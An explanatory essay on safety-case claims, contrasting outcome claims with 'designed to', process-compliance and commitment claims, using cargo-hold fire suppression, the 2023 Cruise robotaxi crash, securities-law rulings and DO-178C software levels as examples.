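# Design-intent and process-compliance claims versus outcome claims in safety cases

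## What kinds of claim can stand at the top of a safety case?

A safety case is an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Companies that build nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and, more recently, driverless cars write safety cases, usually before a major decision such as whether to build the system, license it or put it into service. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the case, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed the idea, traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

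Older forms of assurance mostly meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

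Every safety case has a top claim that the rest of the case exists to support. Sometimes that claim is that the system "is designed to" prevent harm, that the developer followed a recognised standard, or that the developer is committed to safety, rather than that the system is safe. These statements can be worth knowing, but they can all be true of a system that still kills people.

### The parts of a safety case

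A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a fire in this hold will not bring the aircraft down". Evidence is the observable facts that bear on a claim, such as test results, proofs or accident records. The argument explains why the evidence is a good reason to believe the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that the evidence can directly support. The context specifies the conditions under which all of this holds. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, a paper on automated vehicles, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) stress the need for an argument. They write that for systems this complex, collecting the evidence from each stage of development is no longer enough to justify release.

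During flight, nobody can enter the hold beneath a passenger jet's cabin. US regulations (eCFR) require this type of hold, a "Class C" compartment, to have a smoke or fire detector that warns the pilots and a built-in suppression system that they can control from the cockpit. FedEx (2009) announced an automatic system for its freighters, in which heat sensors trigger an injector that pierces the burning container and fills it with foam. Suppose a manufacturer gives the passenger jet a similar automatic trigger and fills the system with Halon 1301, the gas most aircraft use.

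The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on certifying such systems, *Built-in Fire Extinguishing/Suppression Systems in Class C and Class F Cargo Compartments* (2016), specifies that the gas must first reach 5 percent of the hold's air by volume, which knocks down the visible flames. It must then stay at 3 percent or more until the aircraft has landed and everyone has left. The system only has to suppress the fire until a ground crew can put it out.

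For this system, the evidence would include readings from gas probes on a test flight. The argument would link those readings to how a real fire would behave, and that behaviour to the survival of the people on board. The context would name the aircraft type, the longest flight to a diversion airport, the largest cargo load, and how worn the door seals may be, since worn seals leak gas.

### Five claims about one hold

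The manufacturer could put any of five kinds of claim at the top. An outcome claim is about what the system does or causes in use, and a property claim is about the system itself. A design-intent claim is about what the system is meant to do. A process-compliance claim is that the manufacturer developed, tested or managed the system as a named standard or policy requires. The example below uses DO-178C, guidance that aviation authorities accept as a way to gain approval for airborne software. A commitment is a statement of what the manufacturer will do. The figures in the outcome claim and the commitment are invented.

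| Kind of claim | The claim, for this hold | What would show it false | Would a fatal fire show it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fires in the hold cause fewer than one fatal accident per billion flight hours | Fatal hold fires at a higher rate | Very nearly, on its own |
| Property of the product | Halon reaches 5 percent, then stays at 3 percent or more wherever cargo can sit, until everyone is off | A probe reading below the minimum | No. The gas may have been at full strength and still not held the fire |
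| Design intent | The system is designed to suppress any fire likely to start in the hold | Papers or testimony showing that the designers aimed at something less | No |
| Process compliance | The manufacturer developed the control software as DO-178C requires | An audit that finds a required review or test missing | No, though it may bring the auditors in |
| Commitment | The manufacturer will repair any fault it learns of within 30 days | A known fault still there on day 31 | No, unless the manufacturer had left a known fault past the deadline |

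A fatal fire is direct evidence against only the outcome claim, and a single fire doesn't prove even that claim false, because it is a bound on a rate. Suppose a hold fire kills someone after the fleet has flown ten million hours. If the true rate were exactly at the bound of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of such accidents would be 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01, and the chance of seeing at least one would be about 1 in 100. Either the manufacturer has been very unlucky or the claim is false, and most investigators would think the second more likely.

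An auditor who compares the project's records with the standard can refute a process-compliance claim before the aircraft has flown, whereas no one can refute a bound of one accident per billion hours that early. But compliance does not determine the risk of an accident. When FedEx began fitting its foam system, Flight Safety Foundation (2009) pointed out that US rules did not require fire suppression in the type of hold most common on American freighters. A freighter with the foam and one with no suppression system could therefore both pass an audit against those rules.

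A design-intent claim is hard to refute by audit or by accident. The requirements document will nearly always state the intention, so the auditor finds just what the claim predicts. A fire shows that the design did not work, but failed designs have intentions behind them too. Refuting the claim would take something like a memo in which the designers admit to sizing the gas bottles for a smaller hold. ("Designed to" has stronger readings as well, some of which do expose the claim to test results.)

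Whether anyone can check a commitment depends almost entirely on its wording. A manufacturer that promises repairs within 30 days breaks that promise on a definite date if the repairs aren't done, but nobody can show that it has broken a general commitment to safety. FedEx's announcement shows how ordinary prose mixes the kinds of claim. It refers to the company's "commitment to advancing aviation safety", describes the sensors and the foam, reports that the system "proved quick and effective" in tests, and adds that aircraft as much as three hours from land can now divert and land safely. That last statement is the outcome claim that matters most to a crew, and FedEx gives no failure rate for it.

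### Holds that were designed to control a fire

From 1952, US rules allowed another type of inaccessible hold, Class D, which had no extinguishing system and soon needed no smoke detector either. A tight liner was meant to starve a fire of oxygen. The regulation's definition of Class D was an outcome claim, that a fire in the hold would be completely contained without endangering the aircraft or its occupants. The accompanying note covered airflow, which was much easier to check, and gave 1,500 cubic feet an hour as an acceptable limit for a hold of up to 500 cubic feet.

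Manufacturers later built much larger Class D holds, some of 1,630 cubic feet. A large or half-empty hold can contain enough oxygen for an intense fire to burn through the liner, after which the air supply is unlimited. In 1980 a fire that reportedly started in such a hold destroyed a Saudi Arabian Airlines L-1011 and killed 301 people. A fire on a ValuJet DC-9 killed 110 people in 1996. The FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998) recounts these accidents and abolishes the class for new designs.

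The claim that the holds were designed to control a fire by restricting oxygen remained true throughout those years. The FAA's 2016 guidance still describes them that way, one sentence before it mentions the uncontrollable fires that ended their use.

The FAA also observed in 1998 that it knew of no death from a fire in a Class C hold, where suppression is mandatory. This is weak evidence that suppression prevents deaths, because the agency knew of so few Class C fires. It knew of at least four in the preceding decade, against about nineteen Class D fires over a longer period. Three of the nineteen were deadly, counting a 1983 Gulf Air fire that investigators attributed to an incendiary device. If Class C fires were just as likely to kill, the probability of four without a death would still be (16/19)⁴, or about 50 percent. FAA tests provided better evidence by showing how suppression helps.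 They found that aerosol cans in a burning suitcase can burst and explode in ordinary air, with enough force to wreck the liner, but that the propellant does not ignite in a hold already filled with extinguishing gas.

### The linking premise

The argument for a Class D hold is that the hold admits very little air, that a fire in such a hold stays contained until landing, and that a fire in this hold therefore will not endanger the aircraft. The second step is a linking premise, a statement that a given design or process makes the claimed outcome true or likely. This premise may well have been true of the small baggage holds of the early 1950s, but it stopped being true as holds grew and passengers packed aerosols with flammable propellants. Inspecting the airflow would not have revealed this change.

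A claim about design, process or commitment cannot support a claim about results until someone states the premise linking them and gives evidence for it. The main problem with replacing an outcome claim with one of these at the top of a safety case is that nobody has to defend that premise. If the manufacturer claims only that the hold is designed to control a fire, it doesn't have to show that a hold designed this way will control one.

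Claims about properties of the product need linking premises too, and the halon figures show how much their exact wording can matter. Some certification programmes used to average the readings from all the probes. Halon is about five times heavier than air and sinks, so the average could pass even when the concentration near the ceiling had fallen below 3 percent, and FAA tests showed that a fire can reignite in those conditions. The agency now wants the reading from each probe. The test flight also differs from ordinary service because its hold is empty, and halon thins out faster in a full hold. In the agency's worked example, the concentration drops below 3 percent sooner in a hold more than 65.6 percent full than in an empty one. The manufacturer therefore has to add an analysis for a hold at least 75 percent full, unless the hold takes only standard containers.

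Other kinds of claim need extra premises to support a conclusion about safety. A design-intent claim needs a premise such as "these engineers usually achieve what they set out to achieve". A commitment needs two premises, that the developer will keep its word and that doing so is enough for safety. A claim of compliance with DO-178C would need the premise that software developed under that standard seldom fails dangerously, which is an empirical question.

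### Does the top claim have to be an outcome?

Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case "must ultimately be about outcomes". For them, it is not enough to claim that the system's design adheres to safety standards (a claim about the product) or that the developer tested it with state-of-the-art techniques (a claim about process). Either claim can appear lower in the case. They also allow adherence to the developer's own safety policy to serve as the central argument, if the case explains why adherence implies avoiding unacceptable risk.

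In Buhl and colleagues' sample objective for an AI system, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They offer this figure as an illustration and do not defend it. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens would not be a workable test of such a claim. A disaster within ten years would be strong evidence against the claim, since it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the claim were true. But a system a thousand times riskier than the threshold would still have a 99.9 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. The developer therefore has to argue in advance, from evidence about the system and how it was made. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to settle for proxies, such as showing that a model lacks certain dangerous capabilities.

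British safety regulation complicates the rule a little because it relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer can stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A claim that risk is this low is partly about the outcome and partly about the precautions the developer considered and rejected. An inspector could refute it by pointing to a cheap, effective precaution that the developer left out, even if no accident had happened.

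Feakins and colleagues object that the AI safety cases researchers have sketched so far argue from how a finished model behaves at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft fail to crash. This seems right about aircraft, but it doesn't follow that a safety case should conclude with those decisions. A reader who learns only that the engineers took care still needs a reason to think the care worked. The paper's own worked example has an outcome as its top claim, that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and supports it with evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to start the safety case during design. So the disagreement is mostly about what should support the top claim and how much weight that support should carry.

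Loba and colleagues propose a layout for those lower levels. One argument covers risk and contains evidence about both the vehicle and the process that produced it, while obeying the law and following voluntary standards each get a separate branch. They base the layout on earlier literature and their own experience, and they have not tested whether it leads reviewers to better decisions. It does let reviewers see from the diagram when a manufacturer has filled in a compliance branch but put nothing under the claim about risk.

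## What does "designed to prevent harm" assert?

After a fatal cargo-hold fire, the manufacturer could still correctly say that the halon system is designed to suppress such fires. On the weakest reading, "designed to" describes only what the engineers were trying to do. People also use the phrase to make three stronger claims, the strongest of which is an outcome claim.

### Four readings

The possible meanings of "designed to prevent harm" are easier to separate with an example. Suppose the maker of a smoke alarm says it is designed to wake people before smoke overcomes them. In one house the alarm's battery is dead, and a fire kills the people asleep there.

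| Reading | The statement is true if | For the alarm with the flat battery |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The designers were trying to prevent the harm | True |
| Feature | The product contains something whose job is to prevent the harm | True. The sensor and horn are on the ceiling |
| Conditional | The feature prevents the harm whenever it works as specified, in the conditions the designers foresaw | True, if alarms with charged batteries do wake people in time |
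| Result | The harm does not happen, or happens no more often than a stated bound | False in this house |

A claim can be true on any of these readings and false on the next. A team can intend to prevent a harm but ship the product before building the feature. It can build a feature that doesn't work, as happened with the large Class D holds. A smoke alarm can pass every laboratory test and then fail in a home because its battery is flat. The harm can also be absent when the claim is false on every other reading, as when a house without an alarm never catches fire.

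Engineers can test the conditional reading before release, and it is easy to mistake their results for evidence about harm in use. If the conditional claim is true, harm requires either a feature that isn't working as specified or conditions that the designers didn't foresee. The probability of harm in any given fire is therefore at most

P(feature not working as specified) + P(conditions not foreseen).

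If one alarm in ten has a flat battery and one fire in twenty starts in a way the designers never considered (both figures are invented), the alarm could fail to wake people in as many as 15 percent of fires, even though the conditional claim is true. Laboratory tests on working alarms don't measure either rate.

The word "foreseen" can also let a developer narrow the claim after an accident. If the designers decide only then what they had foreseen, they can exclude every accident, and the claim can never be false. Writing down the foreseen conditions in advance prevents this, because an accident within those conditions can then refute the claim.

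A safety case can shift from one reading to another without making a false statement. For example, its top claim might be that the alarm is designed to wake people, supported by a requirements document that states the aim, a circuit diagram that shows the feature, and laboratory results, obtained with fresh batteries, that support the conditional claim. All of this evidence is sound, and each piece supports the top claim on some reading. But the official who has to approve the alarm wants to know whether people will wake up, and will naturally take the top claim to mean that they will. Ordinary conversation encourages this mistake, because we seldom mention what a thing is designed to do unless we think it does it.

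Names can have the same effect. Engineers who work on automated driving use "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only a stable, stopped state intended to reduce crash risk, and that safety is explicitly outside the scope of the document that defines it. A car that stops somewhere quite dangerous can therefore still meet the definition.

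### Why the claim survives failure

A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still for detecting smoke. This is odd if a thing's function is simply something it does, and philosophers have offered several explanations. Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Alarms are on ceilings because they detect smoke. They also collect dust, but that isn't why they are there, so it isn't their function.

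Wright accepted that a windscreen-washer switch that leaves the factory defective and is never repaired still has the function of turning on the washer, because its makers designed it to do that. By the same reasoning, a dead alarm still has its function, even though it seems to fail the second half of his definition.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), based function on history instead. On her account, a device's "proper function" is what earlier devices in its lineage did that explains why people kept copying them. The device doesn't have to be able to do this now, and its ancestors don't have to have done it often. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, for example, but fertilising eggs is still their function. A new invention has no ancestors, so Millikan derives its function from its maker's intentions.

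The difference between established and new kinds of device matters for a safety case. On Millikan's account, saying that an ordinary smoke alarm is for detecting smoke implies that some earlier alarms did detect it, though not how often. But a new kind of safety feature can have a function before any example of it has worked.

In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artefacts* (2006), Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers argue that an artefact needs two descriptions, one of its physical structure and one of its function, which depends on what people intend. "Designed to" belongs to the description of function. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), however, Robert Cummins identified a thing's function with a capacity that helps to explain what a larger system can do, rather than with its history or anyone's intentions. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has no capacity to detect smoke, so on this view the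 claim that it is "designed to detect smoke" would seem to be false.

Everyday English is closer to Wright and Millikan here, with good reason. We can call the alarm's silence a malfunction only because we already think the alarm is for detecting smoke. A brick is also silent during a fire, but we don't call that a malfunction because a brick isn't for detecting smoke. A claim about function sets the standard by which we judge something a failure, so the failure can't refute the claim.

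### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them badly injured a pedestrian, Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the night of 2 October, a woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath.

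About a twentieth of a second after that, the car started moving again. Its software had begun pulling the car out of traffic, and the car dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement enough to make a wheel slip, which triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

According to Exponent, the car moved the second time because its software had the wrong position for the pedestrian, identified the impact as a side collision, and so commanded a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. One of its cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

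Cruise then recalled 950 units of its driving software. The defect description in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, begins by stating that after a collision the system "is designed to perform a maneuver to minimize safety risks" and to limit disruption as far as it can.

This sentence was true on the aim reading, and nothing about the crash is evidence against that. But the aim was mixed. Pulling over reduces disruption to traffic as well as risk, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets influenced the design. The sentence was also true on the feature reading, because the software contained a collision detection subsystem that could choose between pulling over and staying put.

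The conditional reading is harder to judge. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. If that means everything worked as specified, and if the designers foresaw a pedestrian lying in front of a car, then the conditional claim was false. Cruise could reply that the software did not work as specified, because the specified response to running someone over was to stay put, or that nobody had foreseen a pedestrian arriving from a collision in the next lane. People at Cruise said roughly the second of these. Staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case".

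Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also takes the absence of any broken part as a sign of "functional insufficiency", meaning the system can fall short even when its components work as intended.

An outsider can't settle which description is right without seeing the specification and the list of foreseen conditions as they stood before the crash. The published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and Quinn Emanuel did not review the safety of the cars. Smith (2024) observed that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The timings and speeds seem fairly trustworthy, since they come largely from the car's own data and are unfavourable to Cruise. The finding that nothing failed is more favourable to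 the company and harder for anyone else to check.

Read as a claim about results, the statement was false that night. A manoeuvre meant to minimise risk almost certainly made the woman's injuries worse. One crash doesn't settle a claim about a rate, but Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated five days before the other filing, that the subsystem could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

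That is an outcome claim, and it can be compared with experience. Cruise reported just over five million miles of driving before the crash. The estimate implies 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions over that distance, or a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the estimate better, but Cruise made the estimate after the crash, so this is not an independent test. If 950 cars each drove 30,000 miles a year (an invented mileage), the estimate would imply between one such collision every three and a half years and almost three a year. A regulator can decide whether that rate is acceptable, but could not decide this from the sentence about design.

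Cruise wrote that, with its remedial software update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. That is useful to know, but it concerns a replay of one crash, and the software may fail in other ways in other collisions.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had also started from the wider question of whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of them with injuries. Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury, though the two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, describes the recall as "intended to address" defects in the cars' behaviour after a collision. By then Cruise had shut down, so there will be no record from public roads to show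 whether the update worked.

### Statements too general to rely on

Shortly after midnight on the night of the crash, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters stating that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that the car had dragged her. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., which was enough to show that the line was wrong. A vague statement of purpose is not at risk of being proved false in this way. American courts have had to decide when a company's assurances are specific enough for investors to sue over.

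The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided *Singh v. Cigna Corporation* in 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its code of ethics stressed integrity. From April 2014 to December 2015, the agency that oversees Medicare sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures, and in January 2016 it suspended the company's enrolment of Medicare patients. The share price fell about 3 percent in four days, and shareholders sued for fraud.

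The court upheld the dismissal of the suit. A misstatement supports a fraud claim only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. The judges called the code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery. They thought the other statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to treat as a promise that Cigna was complying, especially because Cigna had accompanied them with warnings that the rules were complicated.

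They contrasted Cigna's wording with a manufacturer's detailed description of its compliance work, at issue in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). Jinkosolar's prospectus gave investors assurances they could hold the company to: pollution equipment at its plants, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and a record free of the relevant penalties.

The judges ended the case because they found Cigna's statements too general to rely on. They did not find that the statements were true. The ruling also doesn't protect every statement of this kind. In *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, an article arguing the investors' side, the law firm Pomerantz describes a later suit against Signet Jewelers over the protections against harassment in its codes of conduct and ethics. Signet argued that *Cigna* required the judge to dismiss those claims.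 She refused, holding that *Cigna* had not purported to change the law on materiality.

The distinction between vague and specific statements in *Cigna* and *Jinkosolar* applies fairly well to "designed to", although neither case was decided on those words. "Our system is designed to prevent harm" is about as specific as "we have established policies and procedures". A statement that the car stays where it is after running over a pedestrian is much closer to Jinkosolar's description of its 24-hour teams. Securities law is about what matters to investors, so such rulings are not evidence of whether a system is safe. Still, if a statement is too vague for a shareholder to rely on, there seems to be little reason for a safety regulator to rely on it.

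### When a design claim is a proper step

Design claims do belong in safety cases. Before anyone has built the system, the design is most of what there is to review, and it is cheaper to find a bad idea in a drawing than in a fleet of cars. What matters is which other claims accompany it. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the job of showing that a system will do what its customer wants into four claims:

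1. The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

For Rushby, a requirement is always about an effect on the world, such as not injuring anyone after a collision. The specification describes how the system will achieve that effect. The assumptions cover everything outside the system that matters to it, including other equipment and its users.

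Together, the four claims link the finished product to the result. The system meets its requirements if the software does what its specification requires, the specification is enough to meet the requirements under certain assumptions, and those assumptions hold. If the requirements also capture what the customer wanted, including the unspoken wish not to hurt anyone, the customer gets it. Rushby calls a violation of any of the four claims a fault, and a system can fail only by encountering a fault. Nobody can be certain that all four claims are true, so the developer has to justify confidence in each.

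Read as a conditional, "designed to prevent harm" is roughly the third claim. It is a good step in the argument as long as the developer also defends the other three.

In the Cruise collision, the fourth claim may well have held, if Exponent was right that nothing failed, but the second did not. The software relied on a map that misplaced the lane's edge and on an outdated position for the pedestrian. The car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of much of the space close to it. False assumptions of this kind can make software unsafe even when it meets its specification, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

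The first claim is also questionable. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait briefly for a remote operator before moving. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. If Koopman is right, a requirement to clear the lane quickly conflicted with the requirement not to hurt people. Rushby warns that the ordinary requirements describing a system's purpose can in this way override its critical requirements, which cover the harms it must not cause.

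Assumptions also have to stay true once the system is in use. Batteries run down and maps go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions and be able to stop the system when one is false. Cruise kept its other driverless cars on the road for about three weeks after the crash while it worked out whether the same thing could happen again.

Engineers usually call work on the first two claims "validation" and work on the last two "verification". The distinction matters for compliance claims because DO-178C, as Rushby reads it, is entirely about verification. In principle, a developer could meet all of the standard's objectives while working from a bad requirement or a false assumption about the world.

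## How does compliance with DO-178C come to stand for safety?

In a safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, engineers other than the software developer decide how dangerous a failure of the software would be and what the software must do to keep the aircraft safe. They give the developer a set of requirements and a software level, from A (the most critical) to E. The developer then follows DO-178C to produce evidence that the software meets the requirements, with more evidence for more critical software, and the aviation authority or its delegates review that evidence.

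The American standards organisation RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, introduced the five levels, and DO-178C updated it in December 2011 without changing the approach. The stated purpose of DO-178C is to help developers produce software that does its job, with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules. But the evidence it calls for is about whether the software is correct. Inferring safety from correctness requires another premise, which DO-178C leaves mostly unstated.

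### How a hazard becomes a software level

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the steps under DO-178B, which are much the same under DO-178C. Authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so engineers begin with the aircraft's functions and ask how each could fail. For example, the software that controls a cargo hold's halon system might release no gas, release too little, or release it when there is no fire and leave none for a later fire.

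The engineers then classify each failure condition by its effect. A catastrophic condition would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one can leave the crew too overloaded or distressed to do their jobs reliably. More severe conditions must be less likely, and a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophic one.

| Severity of the failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
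|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 | 63 |
| Minor | Higher than for major | D | 28 | 26 |
| No effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Rushby gives the DO-178B counts, and Holloway gives the DO-178C counts in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an early account of a NASA project to work out the reasoning behind DO-178C. Other published counts give 62 for Level C.

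The rate for catastrophic conditions is meant to be so low that nobody expects one to occur during the life of an aircraft type. One derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure assumes 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition gives 10⁷ × 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 1 expected catastrophe.

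Rushby points out that recent types have production runs in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft were used in the same way, and every condition were exactly at the limit, the expected number would be about 50. Recent aircraft have a better safety record than the calculation assumes, and regulators offer the figure only as an aid to engineering judgement.

These rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems. The software developer has to show only that the software meets the objectives for its level, not that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Rushby thought very little attention had been given to the separate question of why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

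### What a higher level adds

Some DO-178C objectives concern the software itself, for example that the running code complies with its requirements. Others concern how the developer made it, for example that the project's plans comply with DO-178C. The document describes activities that would meet each objective, but a developer may substitute others if the certification authority agrees.

Testing is one example of how the demands grow from Level D to Level A. Developers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests exercised. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* describes this check at each level. Level D does not require it. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can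 change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Suppose the halon software releases the gas if a detector reports smoke and the system is armed. One test with both conditions true runs the release statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the software does not release the gas. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the smoke condition false and one with only the arming condition false. For ten conditions joined in this way, 11 tests would be enough, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

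The higher levels also require people independent of the development team to confirm more of the results. At Level B, for example, somebody independent has to confirm that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

In a preliminary classification of the objectives, Holloway put 21 of the 71 for Level A into the main argument that the software is correct. He classed another 36 as reasons for confidence in that argument and 14 as context. For Level D the numbers were 8, 10 and 8. Level A therefore has 45 more objectives than Level D, of which 26 are about confidence and only 13 bear directly on correctness.

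Test coverage is the clearest example of the distinction. Software can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but the developer then has less reason to believe it is. In the finished version of the reconstruction, Levels A and B differ only in confidence, so a developer who moves from Level B to Level A makes the same claim about the software and gives more reason to believe it.

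Someone also has to check that the developer met the objectives. In the United States, manufacturers' own engineers, approved by the FAA, do much of this work by holding reviews at set stages of development. This arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest. Rushby notes that its defenders argue that these engineers can know a system better than outsiders would, and that the FAA gets far more people to do the checking.

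### The argument that compliance makes software safe

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C only implies. They kept to the document's own words where they could and avoided guessing at reasons it didn't give. They also finished the reconstruction before judging whether the argument was any good. For Level D, the least critical level with any objectives, it runs roughly as follows:

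1. The high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to the software.
2. The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
3. The software therefore correctly does what the system requirements ask.
4. The software therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.

For the halon system, a system requirement might be to release the gas within ten seconds of smoke reaching a detector. A high-level software requirement might then be to open a valve once either detector has read above its threshold for two seconds. (These figures are invented, and a real halon controller would probably need a higher level than D. The upper levels build on this same argument.)

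To support the first step, the developer shows that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to a system requirement. DO-178C calls the ones that can't be traced derived requirements. The two-second wait, for instance, might be a programmer's way of ignoring electrical noise. The developer has to report it to the people doing the safety assessment, because a two-second delay may matter in a fire.

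The second step depends on five conditions. The code has to comply with the high-level requirements, remain robust when inputs are abnormal, and be compatible with the computer it will run on. If several programs share that computer, the partitions between them have to keep them isolated. Any separate settings file has to be correct and complete. The evidence is mostly test procedures, test results, and records that trace tests to requirements.

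A confidence argument then supports the move from these steps to the conclusion, and this is where most of the process claims enter. It has five parts:

- Planning: the developer defined in advance how it would do the work.
- Verification of the verification: the tests cover all the high-level requirements.
- Configuration management: the developer controls and labels every version of the software and its documents.
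- Quality assurance: somebody checks that the project followed its plans and standards.
- Certification liaison: the developer and the authority agree on how the project will show compliance.

These parts bear on smoke and halon only indirectly, by giving reasons to trust the evidence about them. Without version labels, for example, even excellent test results might belong to a different program from the one on the aircraft. An audit that finds the labels missing therefore removes much of the reason to think the software is right, without showing that it is wrong.

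At Level C the developer must also write low-level requirements and show that the source code follows from them. Holloway and Graydon put this in the confidence argument too, after several DO-178C experts agreed that it belonged there. The choice makes sense, because whether the finished code satisfies the high-level requirements doesn't depend on which intermediate documents the developer wrote.

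The reconstruction seems faithful. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early drafts in detail, and nobody at the project's public presentations expressed strong doubts about its overall accuracy. But Holloway and Graydon say that other reconstructions are possible and that theirs may not be the best.

### Does correct software have to be safe?

Holloway and Graydon accept that safety and correctness differ, and that equating them is generally unjustified. They think safety can be inferred from correctness in aviation because the system requirements are assumed to already contain everything needed for an adequate level of safety. If that assumption holds, it follows logically that software that meets the requirements is safe enough.

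This argument is valid, and it answers critics who complain that DO-178C contains no hazard analysis, because that analysis happens elsewhere. But this means DO-178C provides no evidence for the assumption the step depends on. Holloway agrees that it is "strictly true" that DO-178C is not a safety standard.

Suppose the system requirements for the halon system specify that the software adds gas whenever the average reading from several sensors in the hold drops to 3 percent. The average could stay above 3 percent when there was too little gas near the ceiling, as with the averaged probe readings on test flights. Software that implemented the requirement perfectly could meet every objective in DO-178C and still leave the ceiling unprotected.

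The probability that the software is unsafe is at most

P(the requirements are inadequate) + P(the software doesn't meet its requirements).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the requirements omit something vital and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software fails to meet them. The chance of at least one of these problems is then at most 1.1 percent. Making the second chance ten times smaller lowers that bound only to 1.01 percent, so moving up a software level may achieve little when the main doubt is about the requirements.

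DO-178C requires the developer to show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent and, from Level C upwards, that they are verifiable. It assumes that the project's records are complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires the developer to show that the software requirements are complete.

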